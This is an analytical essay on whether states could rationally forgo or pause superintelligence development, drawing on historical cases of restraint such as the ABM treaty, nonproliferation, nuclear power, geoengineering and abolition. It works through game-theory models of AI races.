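Many American experts doubted that a missile shield would work. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary until 1968, argued that the Soviet Union could overwhelm one by adding missiles, for less than the United States would spend on interceptors. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in 1968 how cheap decoys could defeat such a shield. Both countries also had a substitute, since the threat of retaliation already protected them. The United States opened its one permitted site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted almost at once to close it. The Soviet Union kept its site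 around Moscow.

Ronald Reagan had more faith in missile defense. In 1983 he proposed a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and his administration later reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow more testing. At Reykjavik in 1986, he and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan believed in the shield and refused to accept that limit, even in exchange for disarmament, and the talks broke down.

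The treaty survived this dispute and one clear violation. American satellites spotted a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty prohibited. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. A nationwide defence needs such radars, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so each side could expect ample warning if the other cheated.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because he wanted defences against small attacks by countries such as North Korea. The treaty ended in June 2002, and no treaty now limits missile defences. The United States now has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, of a type that has hit its target in little more than half of tests. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a nationwide shield that would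 include interceptors in space, and put the cost at $175 billion.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty comes closest to being a counterexample to the historical premise, because two rivals gave up a potentially decisive technology for thirty years. But few experts thought the technology would work when they gave it up, and each side kept the right to leave the treaty on six months' notice.

### Countries that stopped short of the bomb

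In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Many others could have built them, and some faced enemies who threatened their survival.

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Nixon withdrew some of the American troops who protected it from the North. Washington threatened to cut its support for South Korea, which in 1976 cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have supplied plutonium. South Korea kept the alliance and the remaining American troops. Taiwan had an even stronger motive to build a bomb, since China had tested one in 1964. The United States made Taiwan stop its nuclear weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who was informing for the CIA fled to America.

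Japan and West Germany also relied on American protection. For all four, the alliance was a substitute for a bomb of their own, and the risk of losing that alliance was a reason not to build one. Pakistan had no ally it trusted to deter India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan kept working on a bomb despite American sanctions and tested its own weapons in 1998.

Sweden, which had no formal alliance, gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s. Its armed forces wanted the money for other weapons, and many Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war.

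South Africa went furthest, because it built six bombs and then dismantled them. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling around 1990, when the bombs had little left to deter because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. He also wanted to end his country's isolation. He revealed the dismantling in 1993.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, though Moscow controlled the means of launching them. By 1996 it had sent them all to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, money and promises to respect its borders. Russia broke those promises in 2014 and again, on a far larger scale, in 2022. Ukraine might never have gained full control of the warheads, but other governments have good reason to conclude that such promises protect a country less well than nuclear weapons would.

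These countries show that a state can choose not to build a very powerful weapon even when a rival has it. Their example applies less well to the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI. The United States could offer South Korea protection and threaten to withdraw it, but neither leading power has a stronger ally that could do the same.

### Whether bans collapse when a weapon matters

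Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. She gives no examples. The bans she examines, on expanding bullets and chemical weapons, had some success, but armies could do without those weapons.

On complete bans, the nuclear record mostly supports her. All five permanent members of the Security Council built atomic bombs and then hydrogen bombs. In none of these cases did a great power forgo a weapon it believed was feasible and decisive while a rival could build it. Truman refused to forgo such a weapon, as did Reagan at Reykjavik, and Stalin almost certainly would have refused.

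Partial limits have done better. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, then the chief measure of strength at sea. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the limits lasted until 1936, when they expired after Japan had given notice that it would leave. Like the missile defence treaty, this agreement left every party with large forces, which protected each of them if another cheated. Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would lack that safeguard.

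The record is also too limited to show that a complete ban is impossible. Few weapons have been expected to be decisive, and nobody has tested a mutual ban that both sides found acceptable and could verify. Fermi and Rabi designed one that might have met both conditions, but Truman never proposed it.

The hydrogen bomb also posed a different kind of danger from superintelligence. The Atomic Energy Commission warned Truman that exploding about ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but a country could build them for deterrence and hope never to use them. A country that built superintelligence could lose control of it without ever deciding to attack anyone.

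The nearest parallel is the first atomic test, in July 1945. Des Browne recalls in his RUSI commentary that some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. If they had found a one-in-ten chance, their decision would have been much better evidence of what governments do when building a weapon could itself destroy them.

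## Restraint where large economic value was given up

Some states and firms have turned down technologies that might have made the world much richer, so the historical record of restraint is not limited to weapons. The research group AI Impacts has collected examples in its project on resisted technological temptations.

The researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. They then pick a promising one, estimate the value given up and look for the reasons. Because they search only for successful restraint, their cases can show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens.

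AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for the three cases the group has studied. It also lists about a dozen the group has not investigated, including fracking and human genetic engineering.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
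| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |

The table's figures in the trillions are comparable to McKinsey's estimate for the generative AI of 2023 and far below Russell's estimate for AGI. But they measure the benefit to everyone, while the historical premise is about the value to whoever gave the technology up.

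### Geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year. Side effects such as weaker solar power might cost another $100 billion, but the world would avoid most of the damage from climate change.

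Heninger also estimates the gains to particular actors. A large country would have a net gain of about $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the global figure. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. The largest oil companies might want to protect their markets from climate policy, but they make only $10–25 billion a year in profit, and their customers might punish them for trying.

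Scientists treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, and published only one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments were easier to stop than papers. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so government agencies rarely funded research, and environmental groups campaigned against particular tests. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to test the method outdoors, and opponents stopped them both times. Governments were unwilling to use an untested method, and opponents of the tests argued that nobody had shown it to be safe.

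The trillions are therefore an estimate for solar geoengineering, which may not work. Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (September 2026) says that after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* also questions the benefit, arguing that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies.

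Restraint on solar geoengineering has weakened since 2023. Stardust, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as its customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its chief executive expects the technology to be ready by the end of the decade. Chalmin, who writes for a group that opposes geoengineering, found that funding for the field almost tripled in 2025. *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) describes a summit that drew more than 250 people to Reykjavik in October 2026, a few years after hundreds of researchers called for an end to public funding. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) cites former officials who say American and European policymakers are considering the technology in private.

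Opposition to geoengineering has also grown. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, 34 American states have proposed bans, and Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have passed them. No country has deployed geoengineering and few have renounced it, so most have postponed it without forgoing it.

Stardust's investors are betting that governments will pay for its technology, Hiar reports. A former Trump adviser told Hiar, in *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (2026), that the research could give fossil fuels a temporary lifeline, so their producers might also benefit. This suggests that restraint lasted partly because few people stood to make much money from ending it. But the new interest could instead be due to the worsening climate outlook, which makes the technology more valuable to everyone.

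### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test, because some countries rejected it after others had shown that it worked. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), also by Heninger, calculates what the United States gave up by making new plants too expensive to build. In its scenario, new nuclear plants replace coal for another fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Heninger assumes that under different regulation nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power about 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

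These figures are higher than the range in the project's own list, and they depend heavily on the comparison with coal. By 2022 coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity, so the new plants would have to replace nearly all of that coal power. If they replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. A critic in Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, says that nuclear power loses to its competitors in open auctions and that most existing American reactors survived only because of subsidies.

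Germany's sacrifice is easier to measure because it closed plants that were already running. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion.

Opposition to nuclear power began with protests against individual plants, at Bodega Bay in California and Wyhl in Germany, and grew into national movements. It never won a national ban in the United States, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes during construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. With fewer plants to build, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster,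 and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, just after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters opposed building new ones.

France instead expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and nuclear plants now generate about 70% of its electricity. It had little oil of its own and, unlike the United States and Germany, little coal to use instead. But Italy also lacked both, so politics must explain part of the difference. The French government announced its plan without a parliamentary debate, while Italy held referendums soon after well-known nuclear accidents.

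Nuclear power has gained richer supporters since 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed a possible revival to technology companies that need electricity for AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that the American government is fast-tracking nuclear projects at the expense of safety.

### Vaccine challenge trials

A challenge trial tests a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody ran a challenge trial of a vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

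Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months, saving 720,000 years of life per month. If each death prevented saves ten years of life, that comes to about 70,000–580,000 lives, broadly in line with the AI Impacts range. The true saving depends on how quickly researchers could have found a safe dose of the virus. It also depends on how fast the virus was spreading, because ordinary trials produce results sooner when more participants are exposed.

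Ethics boards have to approve medical research in the United States, and they have good reason to be cautious, because people will blame them if a volunteer dies but hardly anyone blames them for lives that a faster trial would have saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the rules might not have survived. The companies also had an alternative in ordinary trials, which produced working vaccines within a year.

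Resistance to challenge trials was never complete. PharmaVoice, an industry publication, reports that researchers start about 30 a year, around 2% of all infectious disease trials, and that the number is rising.

### Who would have collected the benefits

A gain of $1 trillion a year, spread evenly over eight billion people, is $125 per person. Few people would campaign for that amount, but a company that expected to keep even 1% of the total would have $10 billion a year to campaign for.

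AI Impacts considers the biggest weakness of its cases to be that it is unclear who could have captured the value, and it is unsure whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For example, Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little from finishing their vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. All three technologies seem to fit the historical premise if value is measured by what the people who held back could have kept for themselves.

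The value of AI is much easier to capture than that of geoengineering, because developers can charge for access to their systems. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, about as much as Heninger expects a large country to gain each year from geoengineering. Many researchers have also already built careers on AI, so a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering before 2006 would be much harder to establish.

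### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against slavery was one of the largest economic sacrifices on record, though it did not involve a technology. In the years before 1807, British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and freed the colonies' slaves in the 1830s, and the navy spent decades stopping other countries' slave ships.

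Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort. The same share of American national income today would be roughly half a trillion dollars a year.

The navy, diplomats and courts cost only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest was lost business, including 0.55% for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54% for exports to the West Indies. The total therefore depends on how much of this business Britain would otherwise have kept, which nobody can observe. (The items actually add up to 1.95%, perhaps because some exports to West Africa were also supplies for slave traders.)

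British abolitionists expected other countries to follow, but most did not. Over 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs, and Britain responded by sending more ships.

Kaufmann and Pape explain this persistence mainly by domestic politics. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, and many of them believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. After the 1832 electoral reform, they made up about 21% of voters, and elections were close enough for them to decide which party governed. The parties adopted the cause to win their support, in what Kaufmann and Pape call "saintly logrolls". Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols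 and found that members voted to keep them mainly for ideological reasons.

The planters and merchants who profited from slavery were rich but politically weak. By 1833 they could rely on only 12 to 19 members of the House of Commons. Even so, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, which was expected to raise taxes by 4% for ten years.

Britain's abolition of its slave trade is the best evidence that a country will give up a large income alone, for decades, while its competitors profit. It is much weaker evidence that a country would give up a technology with military value. Bills to end the trade failed repeatedly while war and revolution in France frightened British conservatives, and the ban passed only after the Battle of Trafalgar had made Britain safer. The main places that went on importing slaves, Cuba and Brazil, were too weak to threaten Britain. A rival with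 superintelligence might be able to threaten a country that had forgone it, and the income at stake would probably be many times larger.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and fossil fuels

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) among the cases it has not investigated. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were cheap, but kept using them for cooling.

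In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs and was later revised to require a full phase-out. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation but promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It was developing substitutes that it could expect to sell to the same customers. Consumers still had refrigerators and DuPont kept much of its market, so giving up CFCs cost far less than the total value of the products that relied on them.

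Fossil fuels had no comparable substitute. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. Heatmap News reports that the United Nations now accepts that the world cannot keep warming below 1.5 degrees. Fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Their producers would lose heavily if the world gave them up, while the benefits would be spread over everyone and mostly come later.

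Even so, countries have used less of some fossil fuels as alternatives became cheaper. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, while gas rose from 24% to 40% and wind from 2% to 10%, according to AI Impacts. But gas, which replaced much of the coal, is also a fossil fuel.

Fossil fuels are a discouraging precedent for superintelligence because they are very valuable, have powerful beneficiaries and are widely known to be dangerous. But the economy already runs on them, whereas nobody yet depends on superintelligence. A country that burns more coal suffers only a small part of the harm it causes, while a country that lost control of a superintelligence might be among the first victims.

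### What predicts restraint better than total value

A technology's total value is a poor guide to whether people will give it up. France and Italy made opposite choices about nuclear power. Dozens of countries have built reactors and none has deployed geoengineering, even though geoengineering's estimated value is at least a hundred times that of the nuclear power some countries rejected.

It seems to matter more whether the people who could build or use a technology would keep much of the benefit, and whether they have political power. Substitutes also made restraint easier in most of these cases, with the slave trade as the main exception. Opponents had more success when they acted before many people had invested in the technology, or just after a frightening event such as Chernobyl or the discovery of the ozone hole. These patterns come from a handful of cases, most of them chosen because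 restraint succeeded, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds of success for another technology.

By most of these measures, superintelligence would be harder to give up than anything AI Impacts has studied. Its developers are rich and expect to keep a large share of the gains, and narrower AI might not provide the largest of those gains. However, nobody has built it yet, and the feared catastrophe would also kill its builders, both of which favour restraint.

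Partial restraint may also be worth much less for AI than for nuclear power. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste they produce. But as AI Impacts points out, a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

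## How much catastrophic risk would make restraint rational for a state

Building a superintelligence might put a country's own survival at risk, unlike building a nuclear power station. Premise 4 holds that decision-makers see this risk as too small or too doubtful to outweigh the benefits. How large the risk must be to make restraint rational depends partly on what rivals do, which Jones could ignore because he was asking about a single society. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gives some answers.

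### The same race as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt

People who think restraint is hopeless usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this description is right only if the risk of catastrophe is low.

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to build a superintelligence. If one wins the race and keeps control, it gets 100 and the country it dominates gets −100. Loss of control ruins both countries, and each gets −900. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The values are illustrative, but the structure comes from the post.

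If the risk of losing control is 5%, a country that builds alone can expect 95% of 100 minus 5% of 900, which is 50. The country that holds back can expect −140, because it is either dominated or destroyed. If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each can expect −45 from the 5% risk of catastrophe. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| Risk of 5% | B holds back | B builds |
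|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −140, 50 |
| **A builds** | 50, −140 | −45, −45 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, so both build and get −45, though both would have preferred 0.

If the risk is 15% and everything else stays the same, the results change.

| Risk of 15% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −220, −50 |
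| **A builds** | −50, −220 | −135, −135 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, since building alone would bring −50. But if B builds, A still does better by building too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. It has two stable outcomes: both countries build, or both hold back. In either case, neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Both prefer the outcome in which they both hold back, but neither will hold back unless it expects the other to.

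### The threshold risk

The game changes from one type to the other at the threshold risk. Call the prize W, the catastrophe D and the probability of catastrophe p. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the catastrophe without its minus sign. Restraint is worth 0. The two are equal when

p = W / (W + |D|).

The threshold is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good. It falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post calls nine a conservative ratio, because in the catastrophe humans would lose control of the future and probably die out.

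A leader can't use the formula to find the right ratio, because judging the catastrophe to be nine times as bad as the prize is good is the same as judging 10% to be the highest acceptable risk. The formula does show how the other premises affect this one. If the prize in the example were ten times as large and the catastrophe no worse, the threshold would rise from 10% to 53%. But W is a marginal value, so if narrower AI could supply half of the prize, the threshold would fall from 10% to about 5%.

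The post was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%".

The threshold reaches 50% only if the catastrophe is no worse than the prize is good. The formula doesn't contain L, the value of losing the race, because it covers the case where the rival holds back, and a country loses only if its rival builds. The threshold would therefore still be 10% even if being dominated were three times as bad as in the example. Ash's point about secret programmes is better as an argument about trust, since no country can be certain that its rival is holding back.

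### How sure of its rival a state must be

In the example with a 15% risk, holding back gains A 50 if B also holds back and loses A 85 if B builds. If A assigns probability q to B holding back, restraint is the better choice when 50q is greater than 85(1 − q). A must therefore be at least about 63% confident that B will hold back for restraint to be rational.

The confidence A needs that B will also hold back depends heavily on how much A fears losing. If being dominated is worth −300 instead of −100, A loses 170 by holding back when B builds, and the confidence it needs rises to 77%. In general, a country gains p|D| − (1 − p)W by holding back if its rival does too, and loses (1 − p)(W − L)/2 if its rival builds. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as the prize is good, the country needs the following confidence that its rival will hold back.

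| Risk of catastrophe | Losing is no worse than the status quo | Losing is as bad as winning is good | Losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 69% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 20% |

A risk just above the threshold is therefore not enough in practice, because a country would need to be almost certain that its rival would also hold back. The confidence it needs falls quickly as the risk rises. If leaders come to think that the risk is 30% instead of 12%, they can accept a much less reliable agreement, though the reliability they need goes back up if they also decide that the prize is larger than they had thought. This partly answers Aschenbrenner, who argues that governments worried enough to negotiate would also be too tempted to cheat.

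Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence without wanting its benefits. The United States is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten everyone's survival. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and American leaders regard these outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival will build the superintelligence, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance.

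This government would prefer mutual restraint at any risk above zero, because it has nothing to gain from winning. Yet it will hold back only if it is more than 90% confident that China will too. Both results follow from treating defeat as no better than extinction. If extinction is four times as bad as defeat, and China would also have a 10% risk of losing control, the United States should hold back unless it thinks China is more than 31% likely to build.

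Some people consider human extinction much worse than conquest by an enemy. When the physicist Arthur Compton recalled the worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

States can get some of this confidence from verification. But Katzke and Futerman cite work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets as well. Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because armies and businesses would not yet depend on it. A country could also keep the computers that might train a superintelligence separate from those that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit one set without seeing the other.

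### If the rival is already building

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no catastrophe is bad enough to stop a race once it has begun. He compares deploying a system first with letting the rival deploy first. If the system escapes control, everyone suffers no matter who deployed it, so the harm counts equally against both options and cancels out. The same happens in the tables above. If the catastrophe were worth −9,000 instead of −900, A would do far worse whenever B built, but at a 15% risk A would still do 85 better by building too.

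Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which the prize is large enough for countries to race but too small to justify the risk. Suppose that deploying the system costs 10, the risk is 15%, the catastrophe is worth −900 and the loser gets nothing. In Tan's model, countries will race for any prize above about 12, though the risk is worth taking only for a prize above about 171. A country that deploys first to win a prize of 100 has an expected loss of 60. Making the catastrophe worse widens the region.

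*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though each can expect to lose by achieving AGI.

Tan is right about what happens when each side expects the other to build, but that is one of the two stable outcomes of a stag hunt. He leaves out the other, mutual restraint, because he assumes the rival is accelerating. He accepts that a country can go back to weighing the risk if it has reliable evidence that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. His result therefore depends on whether the race has begun, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence.

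The cancellation also requires that joining the race does not make the catastrophe more likely, which is hard to believe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions. The highest-scoring team builds the first AI, and the probability of disaster depends on how many precautions that team took.

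How far the teams cut their precautions depends on their "enmity", meaning how much they would hate a rival's success. In one version of the model, teams do not know anyone's level of skill, including their own. If two such teams regard a rival's success as no better than disaster, the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind a rival's success only half as much, neither cuts its precautions and the probability falls to zero. These figures assume that skill and risk-taking matter about equally. The teams cannot choose to build nothing, but the model does show why two countries that race might face a higher risk than one that builds alone.

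Staying out of a race can be the better choice for a state if joining would make the race riskier. With the values used above, suppose that B would run a 10% risk of catastrophe if it built alone. A's expected value from staying out is then −180. If A joins and the race raises the risk above 20%, A's expected value falls below −180, so A should stay out even if it is certain that B will build. The case for staying out is stronger if a superintelligence that finishes second can also escape control and ruin everyone.

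This reasoning relies on B becoming more careful once it is alone. If A instead thinks B is reckless, it has an extra reason to build superintelligence first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". For example, if A puts its own risk at 15% and B's at 30%, the confidence it needs in B's restraint rises from 63% to 74%. Each country may think this about the other, which would make both harder to reassure.

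Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger usually rises when teams know more about one another's abilities. In the two-team example, full information increases the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. This is a reason to design inspections that show whether a country is keeping an agreement but not how quickly it could win a race.

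### Pausing and slowing down

The post's threshold is for forgoing superintelligence, because neither country gets the prize if both hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider a pause instead in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, so they have an interest in the answer, but the paper's equations are easy to check.

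Their model has four variables: one state's lead over the other, the advantage of winning over losing, the harm from losing control compared with the value of a safe win, and the uncertainty of the technology. Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses develops the technology more slowly but, by assumption, with no risk.

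A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, it wins about 82% of the time when the uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where 0.15 is the chance of losing control and C is the harm that would result. This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing becomes the better choice when C reaches about 8.9.

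Roussel and colleagues distinguish four "strategic worlds" by which outcomes are stable. If C is below 1.6, two equal states are in "Preemption" and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in "Trust", which is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 they are in "Safe Harmony", where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, "Subversion", requires one state to be well ahead. The leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.

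The thresholds for two equal states depend heavily on the other variables.

| Value of a safe defeat | Uncertainty | Cost at which a mutual pause is stable | Cost at which pausing alone is rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can develop superintelligence. In their equations, however, one side always wins, so the variable works more like luck. The more luck matters, the less a state improves its chances by cutting corners on safety, and the less reason it has to race. Pausing also looks better when losing would do a state less harm, which is one reason the argument about decisive strategic advantage matters.

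The threshold of 1.6 is much lower than the one for forgoing superintelligence. In the post's model, a 15% risk makes forgoing it rational only if the catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as the prize is good. The two thresholds are not quite comparable, though, because Roussel and colleagues set zero at a safe defeat, while the post sets it at the status quo. On their scale, the threshold for forgoing superintelligence is 5.7 if a leader thinks a world without it is no better than defeat, but only 2.3 if the leader places such a world halfway between defeat and victory.

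It remains above 1.6 even then, because a state that breaks an agreement to forgo superintelligence has no competitor, while one that breaks a pause still has an 18% chance of losing to the state that kept it. How much a state loses by forgoing superintelligence therefore depends a good deal on how satisfied its leader is with the present balance of power. A government that believes it is in long-term decline may need far more persuading than one that is satisfied with its position.

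The low threshold also depends on assuming that a pause removes all the risk. If a 5% risk remained afterwards and racing gave the same advantage in speed, a mutual pause would be stable only if C were at least 2.7. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the paper's summary for general readers, says that present investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs. It adds that even if that changed, problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause.

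A state gives up even less by slowing down. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of them always develops AGI eventually, so restraint does not mean forgoing it. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and a country that keeps to the normal pace has only a 20% chance of being first if the other accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, for an expected gain of 18, which is 30% of the difference in value between first and second.

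If the expected loss from the extra danger is below 18, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, each country prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. With a catastrophe worth −900, an extra risk of just over 2% is enough for this, compared with the 10% that would justify forgoing superintelligence in the earlier example. The prizes in the two examples are not identical, but a country gives up much less when it gives up only speed. The "verified slowdown" that Axios described should therefore be easier to justify than a ban, though it would leave some of the danger in place.

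Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Cooperation can last if going slowly brings better returns in the meantime, or if each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating itself. But the first AGI ends the game, so nobody can punish the winner for accelerating.

Suppose the net benefit of accelerating is still 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, going slowly has to bring an extra return of only about 0.9 per round to be the better choice. If the chance is 50%, the extra return has to be 8. An agreement will therefore be easier to sustain if countries make it while AGI still seems some way off.

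In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less optimistic about repeated play. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repetition, sudden new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. But he finds that cooperation could become possible once he adds an existential risk that grows over time.

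### Whose prize and whose estimate

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker with one set of values. Many leaders may not think the catastrophe is much worse than the prize is good. A leader who thinks the prize is twice as good as the catastrophe is bad has a threshold risk of 67%. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader pointed out that superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author replied that this might influence the heads of AI companies, but that people in government do not yet think this way.

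However, the hope of a longer life is a weak argument for being first. If a rival's superintelligence cured ageing, the cure would probably spread, so someone who mainly wants to live longer should care more about whether the builder keeps control than about which country builds it. The same reader noted that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the other side and might share many of its values. At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the confidence a country needs in its rival falls from 63% to 46% if defeat is no worse than the status quo.

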